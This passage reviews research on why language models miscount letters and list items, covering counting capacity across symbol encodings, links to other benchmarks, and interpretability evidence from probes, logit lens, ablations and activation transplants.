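Qwen and Gemma 27B both tend to replace odd counts with even ones. Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether they make this error in the same way by changing the models' internal processing. They had found that the MLP in a late layer of Qwen 32B pushed the answer towards the wrong digit. They multiplied that MLP's output by −0.5, which reverses the push and halves its strength, and checked how many wrong answers on odd-length lists became right.

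The best layer may look good by luck, so the researchers chose it using half of the errors and tested it on the other half. The change fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. An earlier trial on eight of Gemma's errors had given an estimate of about 69%, which the researchers now attribute to selecting the best result from a tiny sample.

Even in Qwen, applying the change to all the lists corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. A different method shifted the model's internal state from the typical state for the wrong number towards the typical state for the right one. This corrected 28–43% of the errors in all three models, but in Gemma it also cut accuracy from 100% to 35% on a set of lists that the model had been getting right.

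Two models can therefore make the same mistake without the same fix working in both. The researchers also expected the MLP change to fail in Mistral Small 24B because of how its wrong answers were distributed, but the change repaired 28% of them. The pattern of wrong answers alone evidently isn't enough to identify the faulty step.

### Cities, chemicals and phone numbers

A general counting ability should work equally well on any visible item. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, tested this with lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and emojis. Vertical bars separated the items, none appeared twice, and models had to count them all. For each model, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between the kinds of item it counted best and worst.

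The difference was about 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The paper's headline figure of over 40% describes only o3. The two smallest differences could be due to chance. The published differences are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists of each kind. With that many lists and an accuracy near 50%, the best and worst of six equally difficult kinds would differ by about 14 points on average by chance alone.

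For o3 and Claude, the effect is too large for that explanation. Telling the models what the separator was or putting tags around each item made almost no difference, so trouble finding the boundaries is an unlikely cause. Three of the four models were also better at copying out a list with a tag around each item than at counting it, which suggests that they could identify the items but not reliably add them up.

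Ríos-García and colleagues also compared lists with equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of items, and differences of more than 25 points remained in every model. This control is less convincing because the number of items can itself affect accuracy. An address usually takes more tokens than a city, so a list of addresses with the same number of tokens contains fewer items.

Letting o3 reason for longer did not shrink the difference between kinds of item. Letting models count with Python raised their accuracy but also increased the difference. Python correctly counts any list it is given, so the remaining errors must come from how the model used Python, perhaps from miscopying the items.

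A 13-billion-parameter model's scores for particular kinds of item also shifted after modest further training on data unrelated to counting. A high score on lists of cities is therefore weak evidence of how well a model counts lists of chemicals, or of how well the same model will count after an update.

### Newer models count lists but misplace items

Some newer models make few errors on short lists. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models three worked examples, then asked how many items a list had, with no reasoning. Qwen3.5 was right 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. Accuracy stayed at 94% or higher on lists of up to 20 items.

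A 4-billion-parameter model thus did far better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did on common words. The worked examples may explain some of the improvement, since Ait Hou and colleagues gave none. Even so, the trouble with eleven-word lists is evidently not a fixed limit of language models.

In the same experiments, locating an item was much harder for models than counting the items. In lists of 20 letters, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 correctly named the item at a given position 83.9% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16.1% when it was counted from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list 27% of the time. The older models that Shin and Kaneko tested had similar trouble with whole words. When asked for the seventh word from the end of a sentence about the Great Pyramid, each of the four gave a different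 wrong word.

Models scored much lower on CharBench's letter-position questions than on its questions about counting a letter. Uzan and Pinter saw a larger role for tokenization in locating letters than in counting them. But models also find it harder to locate visible items than to count them, so part of the difference in scores probably has nothing to do with letters being hidden inside tokens. To measure that part, testers would need to match each letter-position question with the same question about a list of words.

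## Whether the count carries over from one symbol to another

Someone who can count 40 apples can also count 40 pears, because the same counting procedure works on any kind of item. The psychologists Gelman and Gallistel made this a principle of human counting in 1978. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), which applies their work to models that read images, calls this principle *abstraction*.

The principle implies two predictions for language models. A model with a general counting skill should count x's as far as it counts a's. If models differ in that skill, their ranking should also stay the same when the symbol changes. The second prediction can hold even when the first fails. For example, if switching to an unfamiliar symbol halved how far every model could count, their ranking would not change.

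OpenAI's o3 already did poorly on the first test with lists of cities, chemicals and phone numbers, where it was 41 points more accurate on some kinds of entry than on others. But these entries differ in length and meaning. Dai and Fan measured counting capacity with rows of one repeated character, which remove most of those differences.

### Finding where a model loses count

Dai and Fan ask the model how many times "a" appears in a sequence, follow the question with a row such as "a, a, a, a", and tell it to return a single integer. They start with one item and add one at a time, asking once at each length. Only the exact number counts as correct.

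The first wrong answer is a poor measure of capacity, because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length. They therefore fit a step to the whole record. Suppose a model answers n questions and gets a share p of the first k right and a share q of the rest. The fit scores each possible k by

$$S(k) = k\,h(p) + (n-k)\,h(q), \qquad h(x) = x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)$$

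Here h is zero when a group's answers are all right or all wrong and lowest when they are evenly mixed, so a high score means that the answers on each side of the cut are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The capacity is the k with the highest score, provided that accuracy is above one half before it and below one half after it.

Suppose a model answers correctly at lengths 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 and incorrectly at 4 and at 7 to 10. Cutting after length 6 gives the best score, −2.70, so the model's capacity is six. Cutting after length 3, just before the first error, gives −4.19.

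Accuracy falls quickly but not all at once. When Dai and Fan pooled repeated scans of the same models, it dropped from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 lengths, about a tenth of the capacity. At longer lengths, wrong answers tend to cluster on a few round numbers.

The study measured 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning. The median counting capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, although many of these models accept inputs of a million tokens.

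Dai and Fan stress that the median rose only 1.6-fold between models released in 2023 and in 2026, but the 2023 figure comes from four models. From 2024 to 2026 the median about doubled, from 27 to 56. Newer models don't always count further. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618, Opus 4.7 reached 158 and Opus 4.8 reached 133, although the later models are better at most other things.

The number also depends on the scoring rule. In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan let a model pass if its average error stayed below 5% of the length. The supplement to that version, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, reports a count of 2,176 items for Claude Opus 4. At that length a model can be off by 100 on average and still pass, so the old figure measures estimation as much as counting.

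### Eleven encodings

Dai and Fan used eleven *encodings*, each a combination of an item and a delimiter. Eight put a comma and a space after the item, which was a, b, x, aa, the Greek letter α or β, or the Chinese character 汉 or 中. The other three kept the letter a and replaced the comma with a space, a vertical bar or a section sign (§).

These encodings produce different numbers of tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses two tokens for each "a" with a comma and one for each "a" with a space. A Greek letter or Chinese character may take one token or several, depending on the vocabulary. Dai and Fan publish no token counts for the separate encodings, but they found that tokens per item accounted for about 1% of the variation in results within a model, across 16 models accessed through companies' servers. In one model, using the section sign added a tenth of a token per item but reduced capacity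 by three quarters.

These are the capacities of seven of the 16 models on six of the encodings:

| Model | a, comma | x, comma | α, comma | 汉, comma | a, space | a, § |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 288 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 246 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 175 | 177 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 128 |
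| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 89 | 84 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 85 | 101 | 84 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The first prediction fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts nine times as many a's with commas as with section signs, and seven times as many a's as 汉's. Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, far too little to explain these gaps. Llama 4 Maverick reached 55 with a but only 5 with aa. It may sometimes have counted each aa as two a's, though the paper doesn't examine this.

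The second prediction does much better. Dai and Fan treat the logarithm of each capacity C as a sum:

$$\log C_{ij} = \mu + m_i + e_j + r_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, $m_i$ is how far model i lies above or below it, $e_j$ is the effect that encoding j has on all models alike, and $r_{ij}$ is the remainder. Differences between models account for 77% of the variance, differences between encodings for 6% and the remainder for 18%. The 77% is uncertain because there are only 16 models, and its 95% interval runs from 50% to 88%. The correlation between the model rankings on two encodings averages 0.83 but is only 0.41 for the least similar pair.

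### Severalfold effects and a 6% share

Encodings account for only 6% of the variance, even though a change of delimiter can cut a model's capacity to a ninth, partly because $e_j$ captures only the effect an encoding has across all models. The section sign cut capacity to a third or less in five of the 16 models but changed it by no more than 6% in three others. Its average effect is therefore moderate, and its large effects on particular models count towards the remaining 18% of the variance. That 18% also contains noise, because most combinations of model and encoding got a single scan.

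The other part is the wide spread between models, whose median capacities run from 12 to 295. DeepSeek-V3.2's best result on any encoding was 19, less than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's worst. When models are this far apart, even a large shift in one model's capacity changes its rank only relative to models with similar capacities. Sonnet 4.6 ranks first of the 16 models with commas and fourth with section signs. GPT-5.4 falls further, from third to tenth.

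The encoding accounted for more of the variance in a group of more similar models. Dai and Fan ran the same eleven encodings on their own computer with six open models, whose median capacities were between 27 and 75. The model accounted for 39% of the variance and the encoding for 30%, with a remainder of 32%. The encoding's share rose partly because replacing the comma with a space lowered capacity in all six models. Tokens per item also explained more of the variation within a model, about 20%.

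But the model's share of the variance would have dropped even if the encodings mattered exactly as much to each model as before, because that share also depends on how much the models differ from one another. Suppose the effects of encoding and noise stay as they were among the 16 models, at 23.4 units out of 100, while the spread between models halves on the logarithmic scale. The variance due to the model then falls to a quarter, from 76.6 to about 19.2 units, and its share falls to 19.2/42.6, or 45%.

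A test with a row of a's separated by commas can distinguish a model that counts well from one that counts poorly, and the result will mostly hold for x's or Greek letters. The test can't show which of two similar models counts further, and a result such as "counts to 89" applies only to the model, symbol and delimiter tested.

A stable ranking of models across symbols is also limited evidence of a distinct counting skill. Strong models tend to do better at everything, so they would keep their places even if counting each symbol were a separately learned habit. Counting capacity has a rank correlation of 0.66 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of general ability.

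### The format of the answer

The symbol could also affect only the last step, reporting the total. To test this, Dai and Fan kept the row of a's fixed and asked for the total as digits, English words, separated digits or the last digit alone. Seven models followed at least some of these formats. Writing the total in words changed capacity by a factor of 0.80 to 1.28, with a median of 1.00, which is about the same as the variation between repeated scans.

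Past its boundary, about two thirds of Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong answers in digits were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake in words, writing "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. When it had to give only the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, on rows of up to 479 items, so it evidently still got the units right on rows well past the length where it began to drop a hundred. Because the error appears in both formats, it arises before the model writes its answer, perhaps in the reasoning that comes first.

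### Notes with nothing to attach them to

Dai and Fan compared the same models with reasoning on and off. They used the number of reasoning tokens to confirm that the switch had worked in 77 of 90 pairs. The median change in capacity was zero, and half the pairs changed by between −3 and +7 items. Capacity rose by more than half in seven pairs and fell by more than a third in two.

Sixteen of the reasoning models had reached the token limit before they clearly lost count. Dai and Fan quadrupled the limit to 32,768 tokens per answer, and the median change became one item. Eight of the sixteen still ran out of tokens, some on rows of only 40 items.

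Their explanation is that identical items give a model no landmarks to tie a written total to. To test this, they gave three models long tasks in which every step looks different. Claude Sonnet 5, whose capacity was 89 when counting a's, followed a chain of links from word to word for 299 steps and correctly kept a running total through 320 changes, the most they tried.

The reasoning texts fit this account. Of the 697 that ended in a wrong answer, the largest group (247) were cases where the model counted its own output instead of the prompt. It copied the row or wrote a numbered list, then reported where the list stopped, often at a round number. In 434 of the 697, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. But some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, so part of the working may be missing.

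Reasoning helps models that count badly without it, so the zero median is compatible with the large gain GPT-4o mini got from written working on quoted a's and b's. Several DeepSeek models reached only 10 to 15 a's with reasoning off and 70 or more with it on. Most of the other models could already count, without reasoning, to about the length at which their written counting broke down.

Copying is harder for the landmark account to explain. Dai and Fan told two models to pass the row unchanged to a tool, without counting it. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items exactly, and beyond that it left out blocks of 50 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 exactly, five times its counting capacity, and beyond that it added items. A model that can reproduce 448 a's has some way of keeping its place among identical items, and in principle it could number them as it copied. Dai and Fan reply that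 each copied item gives the model a new reference point in the source. They did not test whether numbering the copies removes that advantage.

### Targets among distractors

A row of identical a's has no distractors, whereas a word such as "strawberry" contains letters other than the one being counted. Dai and Fan tested six open models on rows that mixed a target item with others, varying the number of targets and the total length separately. The models answered immediately, and their accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even though every count was well within the range they handled on rows without distractors.

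GPT-4o mini shows the same gap across two studies. Its capacity for counting identical a's separated by commas is about 25. When Zhang and colleagues gave it comma-separated rows of 30 to 40 a's and b's, with about 17 a's on average, it gave the right number directly 10% of the time. A capacity measured on identical items therefore overstates how well a model can count one symbol among others.

### Moving the count inside the model

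Dai and Fan trained a probe on the same six models to find where they hold the count, estimating it from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On plain rows within a model's capacity, the estimates followed the true count closely. Just past that capacity, estimates from an early layer usually kept rising, but more slowly than the true count, while those from the last layer fell. Some information about the length remains, but it no longer reaches the output in usable form.

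A probe can read a number that the model never uses. Pushing the last token's state along the direction the probe had found almost never changed the answer, but altering the items' states changed it in three of the six models. When the researchers shifted the internal count at the items halfway through the layers, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 times the size of the shift. Beyond a model's capacity, the same shift had almost no effect.

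The most direct evidence came from transplanting a model's internal states from one row of items to another. For example, a test might copy the states of the last eight items in a donor row of 30 over those of the last eight in a row of 20, then add five new items to the shorter row without changing the rest of its text. The model should answer 35 if it continues from the transplanted states, or 25 if it rereads the text. In tests of this kind, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gave exactly the donor's count plus the new items in 10 of 13 cases. Gemma 4 26B did so in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Writing a row's own states back into it changed nothing. These models therefore carry a running count at least part of the time.

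It is less clear whether the count is the same for every symbol. For the first version of the study, Dai and Fan broke down the activity of Gemma 3 27B into thousands of separate features and found those most closely tied to the count. When they changed the repeated character or the delimiter, some broad directions that tracked progress through the count remained, but the features supporting them changed. They concluded that the model builds related but distinct states for each format rather than using a single abstract counter. That fits the severalfold shifts in capacity. In the six models studied later, a probe trained on plain rows also failed on mixed rows. After retraining on mixed rows, it was often within one of the correct count.

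### Does counting predict anything else?

If capacity reflects a broader skill, it should correlate with performance on other tasks that require keeping track of something. Dai and Fan hypothesize that this skill exists and call it *task modeling*.

Their best-known result is a correlation of 0.74, across 24 models, between counting capacity and METR's time horizon, after controlling for general ability as measured by the Epoch index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the time horizon from how long the software tasks a model can complete would take people. The correlation is striking because counting a's and writing software for an hour have little in common on the surface.

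The METR result is also the best of many. The researchers screened 66 benchmarks and studied the three with the highest raw correlations more closely. Controlling for general ability reduced the other two correlations to 0.07 and 0.30. The METR result remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of benchmarks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But its 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.87, and it is uncertain whether knowing a model's capacity improves predictions of its horizon.

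The Claude Opus models fit the relation poorly. Over four releases the horizon rose from about 100 minutes to 719, while capacity stayed near 600. The later Opus releases, whose capacity fell below 200, are missing from the METR list used for the comparison. They would be an obvious test of the relation, which predicts that their horizons should be shorter.

The models and predictions for the object-tracking test were fixed in advance. Four objects start in four places, a list of swaps follows, and the model must give one object's final place. With reasoning off, the number of swaps a model could follow correlated at 0.66 with its counting capacity across 22 models. Without the five Anthropic models, the correlation was 0.31, so much of the relation may come from differences between companies rather than from a shared skill. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could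 follow, by a median factor of 4.6, but barely changed counting. This agrees with the landmark account, since each swap is a distinct line that a model can go back to.

The transplant also had a modest effect on object tracking in one model, Gemma 4 26B. Replacing the states moved answers towards the donor's arrangement in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% when the researchers wrote the model's own states back.

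### Other ways of counting

Equal accuracy on a's and x's would show that a model counts consistently across symbols, but not that the skill carries over to a different counting task. Hou et al. (2025) point out that people use counting both to say how many items a set has and to produce a set of a given size. Dai and Fan's encodings all test only the first.

In a harder task in the supplement, each record had a key and a nest of brackets, and models had to count the records whose key matched the innermost entry. Of eight OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 counted 416 matches and the other seven failed at about 32. With the same lenient scoring, GPT-5.2 had counted 176 a's and GPT-4o had counted 88. These two models' counting did not carry over to the records, although they may have failed at matching the entries rather than at adding up the matches.

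The revised study replaces the records with rows and grids of digits. In the simplest task, a model counts one digit scattered among others. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons first, reached 326, close to its 352 on plain a's, so at least one model can count in mixed rows. In other tasks, the model must work out how many cells would hold a digit after a rule changes the row or grid. Several models, most of them from OpenAI, failed at least one of the tasks with as few as four cells to count. Most of their answers on small cases were within three of the right number, and Dai and Fan suspect that the models misread the unfamiliar format.

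None of these tests involves letters inside words. Each item to be counted is visible as a character with a separator, a whole word or a digit in a row. Even the item "aa" can be counted without identifying the two a's inside it. Counting capacity therefore doesn't measure access to letters inside tokens, and a model with a capacity of 600 could still misspell "strawberry".

Apart from one model whose tests ended in server errors, only Llama 3.2 1B, with a capacity of 2, and an experimental DeepSeek model with reasoning off, with a capacity of 10, failed to count past ten identical items. Almost any current model can therefore count high enough for a ten-letter word. When one miscounts the r's in such a word, the length of the count is probably not the cause. The remaining possible causes are failing to access the letters, failing to pick out the r's, and misreporting the count.

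## Reading the count inside the model

When a model miscounts letters, researchers check which quantities are present in its activations to tell whether it failed at accessing the letters, tallying them or reporting the count.

### What a probe can tell apart

A linear probe takes the vector h that the model holds for a token at one layer and multiplies it by a grid of weights W:

$$z = W h$$

Each entry of z is the score for one possible count, and the highest score gives the probe's prediction. Researchers record the vectors for many words, fit W to the true counts and test the probe on other words. The model itself does not change. In principle, the result points to the step that failed:

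| What the probe can read when the answer is wrong | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Neither the letters in each token nor the total | Access |
| The letters in each token, but not the total | Tallying |
| The total | Reporting |

Tallying and reporting are hard to separate because a probe can do the adding. Suppose the vector at the end of "strawberry" holds three separate numbers, 1, 0 and 2, for the r's in "str", "aw" and "berry". A probe that gives each number a weight of one will output 3, even if the model never added them. Reading the total with a probe therefore shows that the counts for each token are in one vector, but not that the model has tallied them.

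### Letter counts and default answers

Datta and colleagues probed twelve open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, six base and six instruction-tuned. On questions balanced across the answers 1, 2 and 3, the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama base models spread their answers about evenly. Most instruction-tuned models alternated between 1 and 2 and scored around 40%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

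The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and layer, using about 1,000 words for each count. In Qwen2.5 3B, probes in the early layers predicted the number of target letters in a single token with over 90% accuracy. At the last token of the word, probes predicted the word's total with over 80% accuracy. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%. Some information about the count is lost by that point, but far more remains than the model's answers reflect.

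The token figure is less impressive than it looks, because most tokens contain a given letter once or not at all, and a probe can score well by detecting only whether the letter is there. The figures for whole words have a similar weakness, because long words tend to have higher counts and a probe can use length to estimate the count.

The probes did equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong, which is also unsurprising, because a model that always answers 1 gives an answer unrelated to the word. For lists, Ait Hou and colleagues found that a correct probe occurs with a wrong answer about as often as it would if probe correctness and answer correctness were unrelated.

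Datta and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find where in the model the correct count becomes less probable than a wrong one. A language model normally multiplies the vector from its last layer by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, which shows the highest-scoring answer at each layer. The researchers tracked the gap between the probability of the model's final answer and that of the correct number.

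In Qwen2.5 3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the effect, at about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The averages cover only questions that the model got wrong. The model gives its most probable answer, so on those questions the gap has to be positive at the final layer. Earlier layers usually don't favour any number. In the models Venkatesh studied, a number first became the top prediction about three quarters of the way through the network or later. The gap therefore has to open in the late layers, even if no correct count was ever being passed towards the output.

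Datta and colleagues also used *activation patching*. They ran pairs of prompts with different answers, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada". They then copied one internal state from the first run into the second and measured how far the second run moved towards the first run's answer. No attention layer had a strong or consistent effect, and the improvements were mostly below 5%. One late attention head in Qwen2.5 3B made the result 10 to 15% worse. The information seems to travel through many weak routes. The researchers did not switch off the suspected components to see whether the model would then answer correctly.

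### Ten apples

Venkatesh, whose five models counted ten apples or ten different words, studied visible items and did switch components off. A third list had nine apples and a banana, and the model had to count the apples. These are the models' answers when spaces separated the words, along with how well a probe could read the number of repeated words:

| Model | Ten apples | Ten different words | Nine apples, one banana | Probe R² |
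|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 11 | 8 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.84 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true count that the probe predicts, so 1 is perfect. The figures come from the layer where the wrong answer settled. For the two models that counted ten apples correctly, the figures come from the last layer, and both models had R² values of at least 0.98 in earlier layers.

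A probe can have an R² close to 1 and still miss the exact count. The probes covered lists of 3 to 15 words, so an R² of 0.95 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 words, and rounding the probe's output to the nearest whole number would give the wrong count about half the time. The R² of 0.997 for Llama 3.2 1B corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 words, which is small enough for rounding to recover nearly every count.

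But even that probe may have detected only the length of the prompt, like the list probes of Ait Hou and colleagues, because each extra apple adds exactly one token. Each probe was also trained on only 13 prompts.

In the middle and later layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the probe was more accurate for repeated words, which the model miscounted, than for different words, which it counted correctly. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the model represents the count well and then fails to output it. A simpler explanation is that prompts with repeated words differ from one another only in length, which makes their counts easier for a probe to predict.

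The logit lens traced the wrong answer to a single MLP in each of the three failing models, 85 to 93% of the way through the network. In Llama 3.2 1B, this MLP is in layer 14 of 16, and the leading number was 12 before it and 8 after it. Venkatesh describes this as the MLP overwriting the correct count. But the leading number before the MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the MLP usually replaced one wrong number with another.

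Switching off that MLP did not produce correct answers. Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words. For lists of 12 and 15 words, its answer changed from 8 to 16. For a list of 8 words, its answer changed from 8, which was correct, to 7.

The larger Llama gave much better evidence of a reporting failure. Venkatesh replaced the output of its layer-26 MLP with a constant, the average output for lists of different words:

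| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The intact model answered 14 for lists of ten or more words. After the replacement with a constant, its answers were never off by more than one. The constant cannot carry information about list length, so the rest of the model must have had a nearly correct count in a form that could reach the output. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because the model itself produced the answers.

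The failure also depended on the repeated item. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 for ten repetitions of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but correctly answered 10 when the item was the digit 1 or 0.

None of the five models answered nine when given a list of nine apples with a banana in the middle. Qwen2.5 3B answered 10, the length of the whole list, so its correct answer for ten apples may have come from estimating the list's length rather than counting the apples. In ten of its 36 layers, the banana received two to four times as much attention as an apple, so the model distinguished the banana from the apples but didn't use that difference to correct the total.

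### What the word alone gives away

A probe at the end of a letter-counting prompt may find information already stored with the word, information the model assembled in response to the question, or both. *Character Information in Language Models* separates these two kinds of information in 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers probed the models after a question about a word's spelling, and also probed the word's own tokens in a sentence containing no question, such as a statement that the word "cat" appears in the sentence.

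They compared every probe with a *word-only floor*, the best score that simple predictors can reach from facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains. For the last letter of a word, the floor was 54.7%. These are the average probe scores above it when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Where the probe reads the last letter | Points above the floor |
|---|---|
| Last token of the word, no question | 31.4 |
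| End of the prompt, no question | 11.5 |
| End of the prompt, after the question | 35.6 |

All 16 models stored spelling information at the word's own tokens, covering the word's first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this information was already in the token embeddings. The amount stored did not reliably increase with model size.

The information that appeared in response to the question did grow with model size. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the difference between asking and not asking rose by about 13 points for the last letter and 19 for the most frequent letter. This growth came from the second half of the network. In Qwen3 0.6B, the last letter was less readable at the end of the prompt than at the word, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it was more readable at the end. Larger models may therefore do better on letter tasks because they use spelling information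 better, even if they don't store more of it.

For word length, by contrast, the probe scored barely above the floor at the word's own tokens, but 38 points above it at the end of a question about length, with three worked examples in the prompt. The models seem to work out a word's length only when the task requires it, which probably involves adding up the lengths of its tokens.

For counting a given letter, the result depended heavily on the floor, which is the accuracy of a predictor that knew only the word's length, which letters it contained and the target letter. In an ordinary sample of words, the floor was 67.6%, and only two of the 16 models had probes that beat it. On words balanced for length and repetition, the floor was 40.4%, and 14 models had probes that beat it.

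Datta and colleagues' probes scored above 80%, but on words that were not balanced in this way. Testing on new words keeps memorized answers from raising the score, but the probes can still use word length. The floor for these probes could be higher or lower than 67.6%, because Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and included words without that letter.

The best of the 16 models had a probe score of only about 66% on the balanced words. The exact count may have been missing in many of the other cases, although a linear probe trained on only a few hundred examples could also have failed to detect it. About half of the readable signal above the floor remained when the prompt mentioned the word and the letter but didn't ask for a count, as expected if the probe partly added up stored letters itself. The part of the signal that depended on asking for a count didn't clearly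 grow with model size.

The models' own answers were about ten points less accurate than the probes, in both the three smallest and the three largest models. Some of that gap may exist because the probes learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the models were given only three. The gap under the strictest controls is therefore much smaller than the gap of more than 40 points that Datta and colleagues found between their probes and their models' answers. Failures to report a correct count probably explain some letter-counting errors, but not most.

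### Letters and list items in the same test

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, tested letters and visible items under the same conditions. Qwen3 8B had to answer immediately, and Garcia considered only its scores for the digits 1 to 9. These are the results, in percent:

| Task | Model's own choice | Probe | After retraining the digit rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of a letter | 49.3 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
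| Items in a list | 57.7 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Animals of one kind in a passage | 13.7 | 98.7 | 60.7 |

Garcia explains the gap geometrically. The output matrix has one row for each token, and a token's score depends on how well its row lines up with the model's last vector. As the count increased, the vectors changed in a direction almost perpendicular to the digit rows, so the digits' scores barely changed. To test this explanation, Garcia retrained only the nine digit rows, which produced the scores in the last column.

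The retraining is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. The nine retrained rows were fitted to labelled counts, which makes them a linear probe, so their success largely repeats the probe's result. That success also disappeared when the model could write freely. With the retrained rows, it scored 0% on the animal task because it started with words instead of a digit. In a chat format, the original model reached 91% by reasoning before it answered. Much of this reporting problem therefore comes from requiring a digit immediately.

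Still, for both letters and list items, a simple predictor can read the right count from a model that gives the wrong one. A failure to report the count would explain this. The usual explanations, that tokens hide letters and that models can't count, don't describe such a failure. Hidden letters can't cause errors in counting apples, and a model with no count couldn't have come within one of the right answer after Venkatesh changed one MLP.

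Both tasks show the pattern, but they may not fail equally often for this reason. The best evidence for a lost count comes from visible items, where one intervention recovered nearly correct answers. For letters, the balanced test leaves a gap of about ten points, and the probe also fails in many cases.

### Controls for the main objections

Each objection to these studies requires a different control:

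| Objection | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe has memorized words | Test it on words that were not in its training data |
| The probe is flexible enough to fit any labels | Train it on shuffled labels |
| Word length or letter identity gives the answer away | Balance the words and compare the probe with a word-only floor |
| The length of the prompt gives the answer away | Vary the number of tokens per item |
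| The information was there before the question | Probe the word in a sentence that asks nothing |
| The probe does the adding, or the model never uses the count | Change the internal count and see whether the answer changes |
| The models are too small | Repeat the test on larger ones |

Shuffling the labels addresses only one of these objections. In Garcia's study, it reduced the probe's R² from 0.990 to −0.042, which shows that the probe with the real labels found something related to the count, though that could still have been the length of the prompt.

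*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for length in another way. It predicts whether a model will solve a programming problem, and subtracts the part of each activation that prompt length can predict before fitting the probe. This works when length is only loosely related to the quantity being probed. In a list of apples where each item is one token, length and count rise together exactly, so subtracting the effect of length would also remove the count. Testers need lists in which some items take one token and others take several.

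A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. The information may be at another token, which may be why the probe in *SubTokenTest* did poorly on random letters. It may also be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Even if a probe can read a count inside a model, the model may not use that count in its answer. When Dai and Fan shifted the internal count in six models, the answers did not change in three of them.

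In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, counts characters and uses the count to predict line breaks. They gave it prose wrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict the next break, the model needs a count of the characters already on the line, although it receives only tokens. They found that it adds up the token lengths, compares the total with the line width and checks whether the next word will fit.

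A linear probe predicted the number of characters from the model's activations after an early layer, with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that carried the count, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. When they replaced the count with a different one, the model's line breaks changed accordingly.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can recover the lengths of its tokens and keep a running total, at least approximately. Probes for the exact number of characters were typically off by about five, which can be good enough for wrapping text but not for counting the letters in a word. The wrapping task also never requires the model to write the total as a number, so it doesn't test whether the model can report its count.
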